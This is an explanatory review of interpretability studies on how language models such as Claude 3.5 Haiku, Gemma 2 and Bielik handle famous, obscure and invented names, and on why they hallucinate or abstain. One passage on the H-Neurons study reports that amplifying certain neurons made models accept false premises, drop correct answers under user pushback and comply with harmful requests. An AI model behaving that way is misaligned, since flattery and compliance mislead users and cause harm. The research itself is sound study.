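# Invented names and obscure real facts as test cases for why language models hallucinate

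## What does it mean for a model to know a name, and how is that tested?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Sometimes a model answers fluently but states something false or unsupported as fact, which researchers call hallucination. It can instead abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Much of the research on what happens inside a model when it hallucinates uses questions about entities, which are particular people, places, works, events or organisations named in a prompt. Names suit this research because a researcher can swap the name, keep the rest of the question the same and see what changes inside the model.

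In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." The questions were in Polish. Some used a famous name, which the training text mentions very often, such as that of the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Others asked about an obscure real entity, which the training text rarely mentions, such as a lower-league athlete. Others used an invented name, such as "Roman Lewandowicz", which sounds like a Polish athlete's name but was made up for the experiment and refers to nobody the researcher could find.

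The fourth case is a partially known entity, meaning a real one that the model recognises and has some facts about, but not the fact at issue. Small Bielik models often identified a famous athlete correctly and then invented an achievement, such as a world championship for Lewandowski, so such a model only partially knows him when the question is about his titles. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example. When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, named a well-known deep-learning paper that he did not write. The fourth case therefore overlaps with the first, because the same name can be known for one question and only partially known for another, and a name that is partially known to a small model may be known to a bigger one.

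This makes "known" hard to define, and researchers have defined it in different ways. Brzezinka used fame, so his "known" list contains athletes whose names presumably appear often in a model's training data. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used performance in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google, for several attributes of each player, film, city or song. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The two standards can give very different results. Even with fairly lenient marking, the smallest Bielik model answered correctly in all five attempts for only 6 of the 42 famous athletes on Brzezinka's list, while the largest did so for 33.

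Invented names avoid most of this trouble, which is the main reason they are so common in experiments. They need no answer key, because no knowledge exists about an invented entity. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, therefore counts any information a model gives about one as hallucination. The supply is also practically endless, since new names can be made by mixing parts of existing ones, as *HalluLens* does for animals such as "Penapis lusitanica". Questions about an obscure village or a minor novelist take much more work, because somebody has to find out the truth before marking the answer. Even then, a wrong answer might be a mistake about something the model has read. The one weakness of invented names is that they may turn out to be real. Brzezinka screened his, but could not check them against every real person and place.

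A model's confidence sometimes indicates whether it knows a name, but not always. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared real and invented inventors using entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy was lower for the real inventors (1.5 to 2.5) than for the invented ones (3.4 to 6.3). But questions about the real Mount Cook and the fictional Mount Silverhorn both produced a specific height, at nearly the same entropy (2.14 and 2.36). A question about a mountain's height apparently prompts a confident number whether or not the mountain exists. This is why researchers also study what happens in the model before it answers.

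### How a model recalls a fact

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, for example, becomes Piet, ro, Men and nea. Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Both parts add to what is already there. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

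$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP. The running total is the residual stream, and the numbers at any point of the computation are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention only gives a token access to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a name is the first place where the model can combine the whole name. It needs to combine them because "Michael" and "Jordan" are both common names, and neither alone determines which sport the man plays. A team at Google DeepMind traced this process for 1,500 athletes in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. Layers 0 and 1 gather the tokens of the name at its last position. The MLPs of layers 2 to 6 then turn that combination into a representation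 of the athlete from which a simple classifier can identify the sport. Later attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. When the team gave the model names without a question, they could still identify the sport with only slightly lower accuracy. Pythia therefore looks up the sport when the name appears, regardless of what the prompt goes on to ask.

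Geva and colleagues had found a similar pattern for a wider range of facts in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They looked at which words the vector at the end of a name pointed towards. For Joe Montana these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", and in the upper layers close to half of the top 50 words for a typical subject were related to it. Switching off early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. When they stopped the prompt's final position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by as much as 60%. Information about what the prompt asks for reaches the final position separately, in somewhat earlier layers.

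*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) sorted the attention heads involved in recall by what they attend to. Subject heads attend to the name and promote its attributes, including some that are irrelevant to the question. Relation heads attend to the question's wording and promote answers of the kind it asks for, without particularly favouring the right one for the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the contributions of all these heads add up. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division when an 18-layer model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The words "plays" and "sport" promoted basketball, football and other sports, while the name promoted basketball and suppressed football. Without the name's contribution, the push towards naming a sport remains. This would explain why a model can supply a sport for an invented name, as Claude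 3.5 Haiku did for "Michael Batkin".

This outline describes only successful recall. Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the model completed correctly, and the DeepMind team kept only athletes for whom Pythia gave the right sport more than 50% probability. The team set that threshold to exclude most lucky guesses, pointing out that with three sports to choose from, a model guessing at random would be right about some 333 of a thousand unfamiliar athletes. The roles of attention and MLPs also vary between models. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar circuit in Gemma 2, but Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) report in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that in models based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recall than the MLPs do.

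### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. For example, the DeepMind team trained one on the activations at the last token of athletes' names, and by layer 6 the probe could identify the sport of athletes outside its training set. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, picked from a learned stock of thousands:

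$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero for any given input. Each direction $d_j$ with its strength is called a latent, and a latent is often active for a single recognisable concept. In Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues found one latent that is active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another that is active on the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine". An autoencoder finds such concepts without labels, whereas a probe finds only the concepts labelled in its training data.

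Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of that direction to the residual stream, $x + \alpha d$. When Ferrando and colleagues added the direction for unrecognised names, Gemma 2 declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same size, since any large enough vector will disrupt a model.

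In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which parts of the model cause a difference in output. For instance, the researcher might save the activations from a prompt about a song the model knows, paste those from a single layer into a run about a song it does not know, and measure how far the prediction moves towards that of the first run. If it moves most of the way, that layer's activations account for most of the difference between the two predictions.

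An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps between one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the active "features" in between, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoder latents. Its edges show how strongly each node raised or lowered the next. The two routes to "basketball" above come from such a graph. The graph describes a stand-in model in which features replace the MLPs, so Ameisen and colleagues check it by altering the same features in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also took the attention patterns as given, so they showed what information moved between positions but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an account of why it moved.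 Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws the graphs for models whose weights are public.

AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that the score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. On Brzezinka's lists of famous and invented athletes, guessing that the name with more tokens is the invented one gives an AUROC of 0.68 with the tokenizer of the two smaller Bielik models, without looking inside a model. Brzezinka's probes score 0.99 or more on the same athletes.

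### Four readings of one difference

A familiarity signal is any internal activity that differs between names a model recognises and names it does not. A latent that is active on invented names and inactive on famous ones may indicate that the model does not know a name, but it could also reflect one of the several other differences between the two groups.

The latent may respond to ignorance, meaning that the model lacks the fact the question asks for. It may respond to non-existence, meaning something peculiar to names that have no bearer. It may respond to rare strings, because invented names tend to contain unusual runs of letters and tokens, and a model could react to those regardless of what it knows about the name. This is a real concern because in a follow-up study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found that classifiers given only the spelling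 of a name could tell real Polish entities from invented ones with an AUROC of up to 0.786. Or the latent may respond to lack of fame, tracking how often the training text mentions the name, whether or not the model has the particular fact.

The table shows what each reading predicts for such a latent. The last column is for a well-known name, such as Karpathy's, paired with a question the model cannot answer.

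| The latent responds to | Famous name | Invented name | Obscure real entity | Partially known entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the fact | silent | active | active, unless the model happens to have the fact | active |
| Non-existence | silent | active | silent | silent |
| Rare strings | silent | active | depends on the spelling | depends on the spelling, usually silent |
| Lack of fame | silent | active | active | silent |

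The first two columns are the same in every row, so an experiment with only famous and invented names cannot show which reading is right, however many names it includes and however close its AUROC comes to 1.0. Steering cannot show this either. If adding a direction makes a model decline to answer, the direction affects abstention, but it may do so because it encodes rare spelling or low fame. Brzezinka makes this point about his own steering experiment. He derived his direction by contrasting famous athletes with a pooled group of obscure and invented ones, so he allows that it may also encode popularity, spelling or whether the entity is real. A latent could also respond to a mixture of these.

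The readings differ in the right-hand columns, where most real entities belong, since few are as famous as Lewandowski. Models make more mistakes as entities become less popular, but there is no obvious point at which a name stops being known, and a model may register that an entity exists without having any usable facts about it. For the follow-up, Brzezinka sorted 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians into ten bands by how often people view their Wikipedia pages, and included 240 invented names for comparison. Even the lowest band is fairly select, since every entity in it has a Wikipedia article.

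## What has been found by comparing famous names with invented ones?

The most detailed account of how a model handles an invented name comes from two prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin plays, requesting a one-word answer each time. For Jordan, the basketball player, the model wrote "Basketball". For Batkin, an invented name, it wrote that it was sorry but could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

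When the researchers removed the chat formatting, the model did guess. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball" and went on to describe the game. The researchers regard this as reasonable for a text predictor. In the training text, such a sentence nearly always continues with the name of a sport, so a model with no information about Batkin has to guess one. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant discourages such guesses. The researchers therefore looked for the part of the model that blocks the guess about Batkin but allows the answer about Jordan.

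### Refusal as the default

The team began with an attribution graph for the first word of the apology, which shows two competing routes. In the first, the sport-related part of the question activates features that promote the name of a sport, much as in the "basketball" example above. The second route promotes "I apologize" and outweighs the first. It centres on a group of features that the team labelled "can't answer", which are active when the assistant questions the premise of a request or says that it has too little information to respond.

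The "can't answer" features receive direct input from features that are active on almost any text laid out as a conversation with an assistant. They therefore seem to be on from the start of every such conversation, whatever the user asks. They also receive input from a group of "unknown name" features. The individual tokens of "Michael Batkin" activate the "unknown name" features, and so does a feature for first names in general, which suggests that these too turn on by default whenever a name appears.

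If refusal is the default, something has to switch it off for Jordan. The team drew a second graph, for the Jordan prompt, to trace what acts on the "can't answer" features, all of which were inactive or weaker than in the Batkin prompt. Features specific to Michael Jordan activated two further groups, "known entity" and "known answer", which inhibited the refusal route. On this account, Batkin's name doesn't activate the features that would switch refusal off, so nothing in the model has to detect that he is invented.

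The researchers then changed the activity of these groups in the original model. The table combines their paper's results with one from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account for general readers.

| Prompt | Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | apology, no sport named |
| Batkin | raise "known answer" and "known entity" features | names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
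| Batkin | lower "unknown name" or "can't answer" features | says that Batkin plays chess |
| Jordan | none | "Basketball" |
| Jordan | lower "known answer" features | sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | raise "unknown name" features | no refusal |

The second and third rows are the strongest evidence for the account, because in them the model produces the hallucination that the default normally prevents. In the paper the sport appears random, while Anthropic says that the model "quite consistently" chose chess. The features that the team raised carried no information about Batkin, so the model presumably guessed the sport, as it did with "Pickleball".

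The results for Jordan are weaker. Lowering the "known answer" features only sometimes made the model produce words that hint at doubt. Raising the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse, although the graph shows them contributing to the refusal route. Perhaps the evidence that the model knows Jordan is too strong for one group of features to override. But the team also had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

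### How much two prompts can establish

Lindsey and colleagues present examples in which their method revealed something interesting. They call these a biased sample and treat them as existence proofs. The Jordan and Batkin graphs therefore show that such a mechanism operates in Claude 3.5 Haiku on at least one pair of prompts, but not how often it determines whether the model answers. A study of, say, 500 invented names could still find that many refusals depend on something else.

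When the researchers intervene on a feature, they hold its activity at the new value up to a chosen layer. Within those layers, its direct effects on other features match the graph by construction, so the match isn't evidence for the graph. The researchers therefore rely mainly on what the model writes afterwards, which makes the chess answer better evidence than any change in the "can't answer" features. They also grouped and labelled the features before seeing the intervention results, so they couldn't choose groups or labels to fit those results.

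It is also unclear how much the model knows about itself when it declines to answer. The researchers doubt that the circuit amounts to even a simple form of self-knowledge, although it separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. The model may just be guessing from how familiar a name is whether it is likely to know something about that person. It recognises Andrej Karpathy's name but gets his papers wrong, which is some evidence for this explanation.

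### Attempts to find the same switch in open models

Ferrando and colleagues had already found latents for recognised and unrecognised entities in Gemma 2, and Lindsey and colleagues say their own results support that work. Later attempts to turn model behaviour on or off with such features have had mixed results.

An informal experiment ran the Jordan and Batkin prompts on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has no assistant training and no default refusal to inhibit. The model completed the Jordan sentence with "basketball" with 72.8% probability. For Batkin, its top answer was golf at 12.1%, with basketball at 3.4%. The experimenter then added the 4,697 features active for Jordan but not for Batkin to the Batkin prompt. With these features at twice their normal strength, basketball became the top answer at 12.5%. At five times normal strength, basketball's probability fell to 1.6% because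 the intervention had begun to disrupt the model's computation.

That resembles the result in Claude, but copying all the features from the Jordan prompt presumably included some for basketball itself, so the result is weak evidence about recognition. Removing the same features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing 4,697 random features lowered it by about 29. Removing a more general set of 106 features, which were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names, lowered it by only 1.8 points. This method did not find a general "known entity" switch in Gemma 2, though one may exist.

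Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for a similar switch in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. One latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. Switching off 200 latents at once had a much larger effect than switching off 200 random ones, the usual control, but it only made the model confabulate more. Incorrect answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to none.

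The most successful change in the Batkin experiment caused a hallucination. The change may have removed a specific check that stopped the model from inventing things, or it may have damaged something more general. The model's answer about chess was fluent and relevant, which favours the first explanation. A change that reliably made the model decline when it did not know the answer, without affecting its correct answers, would be stronger evidence.

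### What surfaces in the model for an invented name

The default-refusal account concerns whether the model answers. It leaves open what the model has to work with once it does answer, and *Contrastive Projection* examines this in Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters. The method takes two closely matched prompts, subtracts the vector for one from the vector for the other at the same layer, and converts the difference into scores for tokens:

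$$\Delta\text{logits}^{\ell} = \left(x^{\ell}_{\text{real}} - x^{\ell}_{\text{invented}}\right) W_U^{\top}$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. The subtraction removes what the two prompts share, so the highest scores belong to tokens associated with the real name and the lowest to tokens associated with the invented one.

Phi-2 completed "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" with "Tesla coil". It credited the invented Ludvig von Vogelkirche, born in 1859, with the "first practical electric motor". The two answers are about equally specific, but when the prompts were compared at layer 28, the top tokens on Tesla's side included "alternating" and "electric", while those on Vogelkirche's side were pieces of his own name, such as "Vog" and "von". The pattern was the same for Marie Curie and the invented Helena Brandström, whom Phi-2 credited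 with a new species of moth. The tokens included "radioactive" for Curie and "Brand" for Brandström.

Vogelkirche's name is seven tokens longer than Tesla's, and the resulting difference in position can distort the comparison. The study therefore repeated the comparison with the invented name Halvard Kessler, using pairs in which both names had the same number of tokens. The model still associated Tesla, Curie and Isaac Newton with electricity, radiation and gravity, while it associated Kessler with his own surname or unrelated tokens such as "lake" and "mineral". Name length therefore does not explain the result.

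The mountain example from the previous section shows where an invented answer may come from. Phi-2 gave a height of 3,724 metres for the real Mount Cook and about 2,800 for the fictional Mount Silverhorn. Subtracting Silverhorn from Cook left "volcano" and "climbers" on Cook's side and "1100", "1200" and "1300" on Silverhorn's. Phi-2 apparently encodes some geography for Cook, but for Silverhorn only what sort of number a mountain's height is.

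The study found no general "hallucination flag" that marked invented names as such. This is compatible with the "unknown name" features in Claude, because the method displays only the parts of a difference that line up with particular tokens, and a feature meaning "I don't recognise this name" may not line up with any. The printed tokens are also only a rough guide. Five networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave almost entirely different top-ten lists for the same contrasts, with an overlap of 0.08. The published cases are the most illustrative of several hundred readings.

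### Planet Xylon and the search for uncertainty

Small models often answer questions about invented things without expressing doubt. This may be because no internal signal marks the problem, or because a later part of the model overrides that signal. An informal experiment tested these two explanations on Llama-3.2-1B and the similarly small Qwen-2.5. The basic real prompt asked for the freezing point of water at standard atmospheric pressure, and the basic fictional prompt asked for it on Planet Xylon.

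The experimenter measured uncertainty by adding up the probability of a list of words, including "unknown", "unsure", "fictional", "impossible" and "exist":

$$U^{\ell} = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{W}} p^{\ell}(w)$$

$\mathcal{W}$ is the word list, and $p^{\ell}(w)$ is the probability that the model would give word $w$ if it converted layer $\ell$'s vector directly into a prediction. On the fictional prompt, $U$ rose sharply at layer 11 in Llama and then fell. In Qwen, $U$ rose several times by smaller amounts, most at layer 8. The experimenter concluded that both models detect uncertainty and that later layers suppress it.

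One attention head in Llama's layer 11 attended more to the fictional words than to the corresponding part of the real prompt. When the experimenter replaced the head's output on the fictional prompt with its output on the real one, the uncertainty measure fell by about 14%. The same replacement with a head in Qwen's layer 8 reduced it by 7%. Copying activations in the other direction raised the measure on the real prompt. These heads therefore contribute to whatever the measure captures, but most of it must come from other parts of the model.

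The two prompts differ in more than a name. One specifies a pressure and the other a place, so a head that responds to any place, or to any capitalised name, would also behave differently on them. A prompt about Mars would have been a better comparison. The fictional question may even be answerable. Moderate changes in pressure hardly move the freezing point of water, so "about 0 °C" would be a fair answer for most planets where water can be liquid. The experimenter got similar results after varying the prompts and moving the fictional words around in the sentence, but the two questions still differed in content.

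A second difficulty is that the word list also contains "made", "up" and the fragment "'t" from words like "isn't", which are common in sentences that express no doubt. Some of the changes in the measure are also tiny. Switching off two heads in layer 4 of one model raised it by only 0.000009 and 0.000016. The experimenter describes the head in layer 11 as a detector of rare or out-of-place tokens, which seems the safest interpretation. A model could have such a detector without having an internal signal that it lacks an answer.

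### When the same prompt gives different answers

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, avoided mismatched prompts by comparing different completions of the same prompt. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so one prompt can lead to a true completion on one run and a false one on the next. Akarlar wrote 61 prompts and had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, complete each of them 20 times, then sorted the completions into correct, hallucinated and other by searching for key phrases. Of the 61 prompts, 27 "bifurcated", meaning that at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated.

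Of the 61 prompts, 22 refer to invented things, such as the Krasnov Effect in quantum mechanics, the Edict of Valstrom and the island nation of Veridalia. Eight of these bifurcated, compared with 13 of the 14 prompts with a false premise about something real, such as the Amazon being in Europe. In total, the prompts about invented things produced 393 hallucinations in 440 completions (89%). Another 38 completions were correct, though the model cannot have been recalling facts, because there are none to recall about something like the Edict of Valstrom. Akarlar describes the model as occasionally correcting itself.

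The 38 correct completions are very unevenly spread:

| Invented thing | Prompts | Correct completions |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars and scientists | 5 | 20 of 100 |
| Scientific laws, theorems and constants | 7 | 16 of 140 |
| Treaties, battles and other historical events | 5 | 2 of 100 |
| Cities, countries and mountains | 3 | 0 of 60 |
| Minerals and compounds | 2 | 0 of 40 |

The model seems far more likely to invent details of a battle than of a mathematician's work, although all these names are fictional. However, the groups are small, and key phrases are a crude way to mark an answer.

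To find where true and false completions part, Akarlar compared the model's predictions at each step $t$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

$$D^{(t)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\bar{P}^{(t)}_{\text{hall}} \,\|\, \bar{P}^{(t)}_{\text{corr}}\right)$$

The divergence compares the average predictions over hallucinated runs with those over correct runs. It is necessarily zero before the first generated token, because the runs have the same input. It jumps after that token, and Akarlar concludes that the model commits to a hallucination almost at once. But by then the runs contain different words, so their predictions would be expected to differ. Akarlar concedes that the method measures the consequences of the split and not its cause. The average divergence was 3.06 for invented things and 5.34 for ordinary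 factual questions. These averages are supposed to cover prompts that bifurcated, but the count reported for invented things is 19, and only eight of those prompts bifurcated.

#### Patching one run into another

The study's main result comes from activation patching. Akarlar copied a single layer's activations from a hallucinated run into a correct run of the same prompt, and the other way round. In the best case for each direction, patching turned a correct run into a hallucination 87.5% of the time and corrected a hallucinated run 33.3% of the time. Akarlar likens hallucination to a basin that is easy to fall into and hard to climb out of. The percentages pool eight prompts, with three trials each, across invented things and the other categories, so there is no patching result for invented names alone.

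The contrast between the two directions may also depend heavily on how rarely the model answers these prompts correctly to begin with. When Akarlar resampled them without any patch, only 10.4% of completions were correct, so almost any disturbance to a correct run might make it go wrong. Controls could measure how often a harmless patch does this, for example by patching one correct run into another, but all the study's controls concern rescue.

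The study gives four different rescue rates for the same patch, at layer 20 and the first generated step: 33.3%, 29.2%, 20.8% and 12.5%. These correspond to eight, seven, five and three successes in 24 trials. The lowest equals the rate for patching in activations from an unrelated prompt. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and suggests at least 100 trials per condition, which seems right.

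#### What the prompt gives away

Akarlar trained a probe to predict how often each prompt would lead to hallucination, using the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. At layer 15, its predictions had a correlation of 0.776 with the actual rates, but within the 22 prompts about invented things the correlation was −0.05. The probe apparently detected the kind of prompt, and kinds differ in how often they lead to hallucination, but it could not predict which invented names would do so more often.

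The probe already reached a correlation of 0.62 at the first layer. In Pythia, facts about athletes became available at the name only over layers 2 to 6. If Qwen works at all similarly, a signal in the first layer probably reflects the wording of the prompt, because the model would not yet have retrieved any facts. The prompts about invented things have a distinctive style, with treaties, edicts and grandly named theorems, and the probe may have learned that style.

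### The question matters as well as the name

The differences between battles and mathematicians fit the results of a larger study that used only invented subjects. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models questions about 3,000 invented subjects and compared hallucination rates across relations, the kinds of fact a question asks for. The models hallucinated more on relations where a simple linear formula more closely approximates the model's step from subject to answer. Across 60 combinations of model and relation, the correlation stayed between 0.682 and 0.687 after the researchers controlled for the length of the names and prompts.

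One explanation is that for such relations a model can produce a plausible answer about almost any subject, as Phi-2 did when it gave a height for Mount Silverhorn. Other relations may depend more on a stored fact about the particular subject, so an unfamiliar name gives the model less to base an answer on. The correlation does not prove this, but it makes the choice of question important. "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" can be answered with one of a few common words. Asking for Batkin's birthplace or coach might have produced a different balance between guessing and refusing.

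### From real mistakes to invented names

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from mistakes about real things, whereas the studies so far start with an invented name and look for what is different inside the model. They had six models answer quiz questions from TriviaQA and measured how much each MLP neuron contributed while the model wrote its answer. They then trained a classifier to predict hallucination from as few neurons as possible, and it generally needed fewer than one in a thousand. They also tested the classifier on questions about invented things, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap".

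The classifier built on the chosen neurons worked in five of the six models, with an accuracy between 71.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 96.7% in Llama-3.3-70B. In Llama-3.1-8B it scored 43.1%, below the 50.6% of a classifier built on random neurons. Its advantage over random neurons also varied among the other models. In one Mistral model, it scored 91.1% on the invented questions, only about ten points above the 80.9% for random neurons. In Gemma-3-27B the gap was almost 38 points.

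The researchers then scaled the activity of these neurons up and down. Increasing it generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading information in the prompt, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons encode a general tendency to go along with the user. If so, a model that names a manufacturer for "volor pri octacap" does so partly because the user asked for one. This tendency differs from a familiarity signal but could operate alongside one. In the Batkin prompt, for instance, it might strengthen the route that names a sport without affecting whether the model recognises the name.

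*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a re-test, confirmed that small groups of neurons predict hallucination and that suppressing them changes accuracy more than suppressing random ones. It did not confirm that these particular neurons are special. The selection procedure tends to pick a few representatives from large clusters of neurons that behave alike, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets.

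### Which of the four readings can these designs exclude?

Comparing a famous name with an invented one cannot by itself show whether a model responds differently because it knows nothing about the invented name, because the name refers to nothing real, because the string is rare, or because the name is not famous. A study needs something else in its design to rule out any of these explanations.

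The graphs of Claude have the advantage of showing what feeds each group of features. If the "unknown name" features come on for names in general, they are not responding specifically to non-existence. Another case in the paper supports this. Similar features were active when the model declined to answer a question about Josh Batson, a real but less well-known author. The tokens of "Batkin" also feed the "unknown name" features directly, perhaps partly because of their unusual spelling, so it is harder to rule out that the features respond to rare strings. The graphs also cannot separate ignorance from lack of fame, since Jordan is famous and the model knows his sport.

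The classifier of Gao and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that non-existence does not cause the signal it uses, because it learned from mistakes about real things and still worked on invented ones in most of the models. Lack of fame could still be the cause, since the quiz questions a model gets wrong may well concern less famous things. The token-matched names in Phi-2 rule out a name's length as an explanation, but not its spelling. The Planet Xylon prompts rule out none of the four explanations, though the experimenter's own description of the main head favours rare strings.

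Akarlar samples the same prompt repeatedly, so the name stays the same, and its spelling, fame or existence cannot explain why some completions are wrong and others are not. The study of relations shows that non-existence alone cannot explain how often a model hallucinates, since all its subjects are invented and the rate still varies with the question. But when a signal differs between names, neither design shows what the signal responds to. Separating the model's ignorance from a name's lack of fame requires obscure real entities about which the model knows the answer, and none of these studies singles them out.

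## What is found when the unknown cases are real names or real questions?

Researchers can check a model's answers about real names against known facts, so they can sort the names by what the model gets right rather than by fame. Ferrando and colleagues did this in November 2024, and many later studies of familiarity signals start from their results. Their measurements come mostly from real players, films, cities and songs listed in Wikidata, a public database of facts, although their best-known examples include invented names, such as the basketball player Wilson Brown and the film "20 Angry Men".

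### Sorting names by what the model gets right

The team took almost 35,000 entities from Wikidata: about 7,500 basketball players, 10,900 films, 7,900 cities and 8,400 songs. They also took attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a film's director, cast, genre and length. Gemma 2 completed sentences like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and a program compared each completion with Wikidata, allowing for small differences in spelling.

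The rule for "known" (at least two attributes right) and "unknown" (none right) leaves out entities with exactly one right answer, such as a player whose team Gemma names correctly but whose birthplace and birth date it gets wrong. Gemma evidently has some information about him. Including players like him would have made the two groups less distinct. But they are also the cases in which the model can recognise a name without knowing the answer, so without them it is hard to tell whether a latent tracks recognition of the name or knowledge of the answer.

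The rule doesn't catch every such case. A film has six attributes, and it still counts as known if the model gets the director and genre right but the other four wrong. The model also probably guessed some attributes of the discarded entities correctly, since a city's country is often easy to guess from its name. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that guessing and failed recall make the labels imperfect.

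These labels still have one clear advantage over a comparison with invented names. Every name in both groups belongs to a real entity, so non-existence cannot explain a difference between the groups. The difference could still come from fame, because the model presumably gets more right about entities that its training text mentions often.

### A score for each latent

To find latents that distinguish the groups, the team recorded which ones were active at the last token of each name. The separation score of latent $j$ for unknown entities is

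$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f$ is the share of names in each group on which the latent is active at all. Suppose a latent is active on 400 of 500 unknown films and 50 of 500 known ones. Its score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, where 1 would be perfect separation and 0 would mean no difference. The score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed.

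The team wanted latents that work for any kind of entity, so they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types. If the latent in the example scored 0.6 on songs, 0.5 on players and 0.2 on cities, it would rank below one that scored 0.3 on all four types. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of tokens in random text, since those could hardly be specific to names.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The most general latents were also in the middle layers. This fits the findings in Pythia, where facts about an athlete became available a few layers after the model had read his name. A signal that depends on whether the model found any facts could appear only after the model tried to retrieve them, but a signal of fame might appear at the same depth.

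Ferrando and colleagues used the top-ranked latent of each kind in their later experiments. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) measured how well each one separates known from unknown names, using 800 real names that played no part in selecting the latents. The AUROC was 0.874 for the known-entity latent, in layer 13, and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent, in layer 15.

Invented names give much cleaner results in the same model. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A latent in layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented cases and none of the real ones, and a probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. The comparison is rough because the latents and measures differ, but it suggests that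 invented names make a familiarity signal look more reliable than it is among real names.

### Two checks on the latents

Ferrando and colleagues also tested their latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. The table shows how many of the titles activated each latent.

| Titles that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |
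| the known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13% |

These songs exist, but they came out after the model's training text ended, so the text could not have described them. For the model, their titles are therefore like invented ones, although nobody made them up for an experiment. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither latent. Song titles often repeat ordinary phrases or the titles of older songs, which may explain some of this, and the researchers allow that the training text may have contained some of the titles.

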